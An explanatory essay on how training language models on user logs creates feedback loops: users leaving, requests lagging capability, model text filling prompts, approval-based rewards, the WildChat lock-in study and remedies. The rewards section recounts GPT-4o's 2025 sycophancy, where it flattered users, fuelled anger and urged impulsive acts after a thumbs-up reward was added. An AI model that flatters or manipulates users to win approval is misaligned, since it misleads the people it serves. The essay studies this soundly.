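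Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied this loop in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their model also includes newcomers. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users and an average loss of $\mathcal{R}_k$, then in the next round it has

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \nu(\mathcal{R}_k)\,\lambda_k^{(t)} + b_k,$$

where $\nu$ is the fraction who stay and $b_k$ is the number who join. With the retention rates above, and a tenth of newcomers belonging to the smaller group, its share settles at about 3.6%. New arrivals keep the group from vanishing, but it ends up with about a third of the share it has among people trying the product.

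In the full model, retention also depends on how well the product serves the group, which depends on the group's share of the data. If the worse service cuts the group's retention to 75%, its share settles at 2.2%. Hashimoto and colleagues show that the spiral can start even when two groups are the same size and get equally good service. In one simulation, chance left one group with slightly fewer users, so the next classifier fitted the other group slightly better. After 500 rounds, the first group had almost disappeared.

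In the model, each person belongs to one group and decides independently whether to stay, based on that group's average loss. Every remaining user supplies one data point, and the developer trains only on the latest round. Real developers can keep old logs, which would slow the spiral.

The spiral also depends on a tradeoff in which serving one group better means serving the other worse. The simulated classifier had to separate its data with a single straight line, which made this tradeoff severe. A large language model can usually tell from a prompt whether someone wants help with Portuguese or Python, and can learn to handle both. The danger is probably greater for habits that affect every user, such as the length of the model's answers or how often it asks questions.

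People can also abandon a model without leaving the product. Cursor offers other companies' models alongside its own model, Composer, and Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a Cursor engineer who studies, among other things, why programmers quietly switch models mid-task. Offering several models gives Cursor an unusual advantage because it can still see some of the requests people make after switching away from Composer, whereas OpenAI doesn't see what people ask after they leave ChatGPT for a rival.

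But Cursor can train only on data from users who have Privacy Mode off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Firms with confidential code have good reason to turn it on, so the training data probably contains few of their requests, much as consumer chatbots' training data contains few requests from business customers.

### Those who stay learn what to ask for

Someone who gets good recipes and bad tax advice from a chatbot will probably keep asking for recipes and stop asking about taxes. From the logs alone, it would look as if this person had no more tax questions.

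Let $W(x)$ be how often people need help with $x$, and $a(x)$ the probability that they ask the model when they do. The pool then contains each request in proportion to the product of the two,

$$D(x) \propto W(x)\,a(x).$$

Suppose a kind of task makes up 5% of what people need help with. They ask the model for help with it only 10% of the time, because the model used to fail at it, but they ask 80% of the time for everything else. The task then makes up 0.65% of the logs. If a new model can do the task and people come to trust it with that task as much as with others, the task's share of requests will rise to 5%, nearly eight times its share in the logs the developer trained on.

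Logs therefore lag behind what models can do. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. A prompt pool collected the year before would have had too few of those conversations.

Old requests also tend to be too easy. Cursor found that Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems during RL. A model learns almost nothing from a problem it always solves, because RL depends on some responses scoring better than others. Logs are likely to contain many problems like this, since users choose requests they think the current model can handle. Updating the model every five hours gives Cursor recent data, but users still have to discover that the model has improved before they try anything harder.

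### The model's own text fills the prompt

In a long conversation, most of the prompt may be the model's own writing. If a user's messages average 50 tokens and the responses average 300, the prompt for the tenth response contains 500 tokens from the user and 2,700 from the model, so the model wrote 84% of it. A bad assumption in the second response can still affect the model's answers and the user's questions eight responses later.

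Coding agents extend this loop beyond a single conversation. When a programmer keeps one of Composer's edits, it becomes part of the code that Composer reads later, even in a new session. The more edits programmers keep, the more of the pool is the model's own work, including unnoticed bugs.

This differs from model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when developers train a model to imitate model-written text. In SFT with masking, and in RL, the earlier text is only context. Training with such context can be useful because a deployed model has to recover from its own mistakes. The risk of collapse is greater if the developer also trains the model to predict the logged code and conversations, since it learns to reproduce earlier models' habits.

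### Rewards favour what pleases users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good and users in an A/B test liked it. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.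 A model updated every five hours could have gone through about nine more updates between that Friday and Sunday.

Programmers have some protection from this because code can fail. A user who likes an edit on Monday may delete it on Tuesday when the program crashes, and a reward based on whether edits persist can reflect that if Cursor waits long enough to measure it. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor currently gets most feedback within an hour, but they expect slower, clearer feedback as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job may not learn for years whether its encouragement was good advice.

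### Looking for a loop in WildChat

None of this shows how strong these loops are in practice. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for one such loop. They suspected that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from people who have become more confident in those beliefs, leaving fewer ideas in circulation. If so, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied, especially when a model trained on newer data replaces an old one.

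They tested this on a version of WildChat with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. For most of the analysis, they removed 97,809 conversations that shared an opening with more than 75 others. A language model extracted concepts from the conversations, and the team arranged about 5.4 million of these in a tree, with specific concepts grouped into broader clusters. For two randomly chosen concepts $u$ and $v$, let $T_{uv}$ be the smallest cluster that contains both. With $|T|$ for the size of the whole tree, the diversity score is

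$$1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}.$$

The measure equals 1 if random pairs of concepts share only the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts are the same. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion, roughly the 2.5% most connected with values.

The researchers then tested whether the trend in diversity changed suddenly on three dates when WildChat switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They reasoned that most other influences, such as the mix of users, change gradually.

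On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. Other measures showed the same change at two of the switches but were mixed for the third, a GPT-3.5 update. When the team followed heavy users individually, version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

The long-term trends were less consistent. Diversity on value-related subjects fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Diversity across all subjects fell for both models, but GPT-3.5's trend reversed when the researchers removed templated messages, so its apparent decline probably came from scripts more than from people.

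Several other things could explain the bends. A new version can differ in style, cost or refusals, and any of these could change what people ask without the model having learned from its users. A popular link on Reddit could bring many similar visitors at once near the date of a switch. GPT-4's four-month absence from the site may also have changed who used the site, although the analysis of individual users adjusts for that. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

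The argument also holds only if WildChat's users resemble the people whose conversations OpenAI trained on, since OpenAI may never have trained on WildChat. The comparisons with ChatGPT and Bing Copilot suggest the resemblance is loose. The study is reasonable evidence that users' messages changed around model updates, but weak evidence that training on users' conversations caused the change.

The logs also make it hard to separate the effects of users learning what the model does well from the effects of users quitting. Among heavy users, diversity tended to fall with more use, which could be because they had settled on what the model did well. Among light users it tended to rise, and Qiu and colleagues suspect this is partly because those who found the model unhelpful stopped using it.

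Their theory also predicts when a group of one model and $N-1$ users will settle on a false belief. The model gives each user's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the model's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Users treat the model's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is greater than 1, this double counting makes everyone confident in a wrong answer. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be just above 0.1.

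That condition seems easy to meet because it assumes the model gives each user a fixed weight, regardless of how many there are. Training usually averages over users, so each one counts for less as the number grows. If their combined weight is 1, the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$, and the group goes wrong only if people trust the model more than themselves. Some people do, but this condition is much harder to meet.

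### Remedies

Developers can reweight the pool to restore a shrinking group's influence. In the retention example, each of the group's prompts would have to count about three times as much as a majority prompt to bring the group's share back from 3.5% to 10%. But the people who remain differ from those who left. If the members who wanted letters stayed and those who wanted tax advice left, reweighting would give more weight to the requests for letters without recovering the missing tax questions.

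A developer also has to know which prompts belong to the group. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to any example with a high loss. In one form, their method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(\ell(\theta;x) - \eta,\,0\big)^2\Big],$$

which ignores examples with a loss below $\eta$ and counts the worst ones most heavily. They tried it on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowd workers copied out tweets with its help and said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers simulated later rounds from their answers. The method raised retention for the minority dialect from 70% to 85% and only slightly lowered it for the majority. These were survey answers from people typing assigned text, so they may not predict who would really leave.

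High loss can come from a garbled message or a deliberate attack as well as from neglect, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that their method has trouble telling such examples from a real minority. On a site with as many scripts and jailbreak attempts as WildChat, a developer would have to clean the pool carefully before using it.

Per-user caps, like the one in InstructGPT, stop the most active users from dominating the prompt pool. They don't correct for the absence of users who have left, because those users no longer send prompts.

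Outside corpora can supply requests from people who never adopted the product, and they help most when their users differ from the developer's own. Corpora of chatbot logs have the same lag, though, because their users also asked for what they thought a chatbot could do. Material that people didn't write for a chatbot avoids this lag. *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that Cursor, which trained the model jointly with SpaceX's AI division, combined trillions of tokens of Cursor data with research papers, scientific tasks and other professional work. Cursor wanted to make the model more broadly capable, but the wider mix should also make it less dependent on what Cursor's users ask.

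Written prompts are the best remedy for the lag, because a developer can write a task before any user thinks to try it. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified problems and ways to check the solutions, and large groups of agents built the environments. Many of the problems had to be so hard that even leading models could not solve them.

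Neglected problems can also be easy ones, however. A novice's confused question about a spreadsheet may be easy for the model and still be missing from the pool. To write prompts for users who have left, the developer has to find out what they wanted, perhaps by interviewing them or reading their complaints to customer support.

A fixed test set can show when something has gone wrong, though it doesn't repair the pool. In the example where the badly served tenth of users left, the live average rose from 0.76 to 0.80, but an unchanged model would still score 0.76 on a test that kept the original mix of requests. The developer should also report each group's score separately, because a 20-point fall in a group that makes up a tenth of the test lowers the overall score by only two points.

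Cursor's internal test, CursorBench, draws on real sessions from the company's own engineers, as Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. One task consists of an error report and the word "fix", which is much closer to how programmers write than a tidy benchmark question is. However, engineers at an AI company are unusually experienced users. Cursor also disclosed that Grok 4.5 had an advantage on CursorBench because its training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code.

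Fixed tests also go out of date as people's requests change, so Cursor combines CursorBench with measurements from live use. To measure feedback loops, a developer could keep a random sample of users on an older model for several months, then compare their requests and the share who leave with those of everyone else. A short A/B test can show which version people currently prefer, but it will probably end before many of them have left or changed what they ask for. Qiu and colleagues think that companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run randomised experiments.
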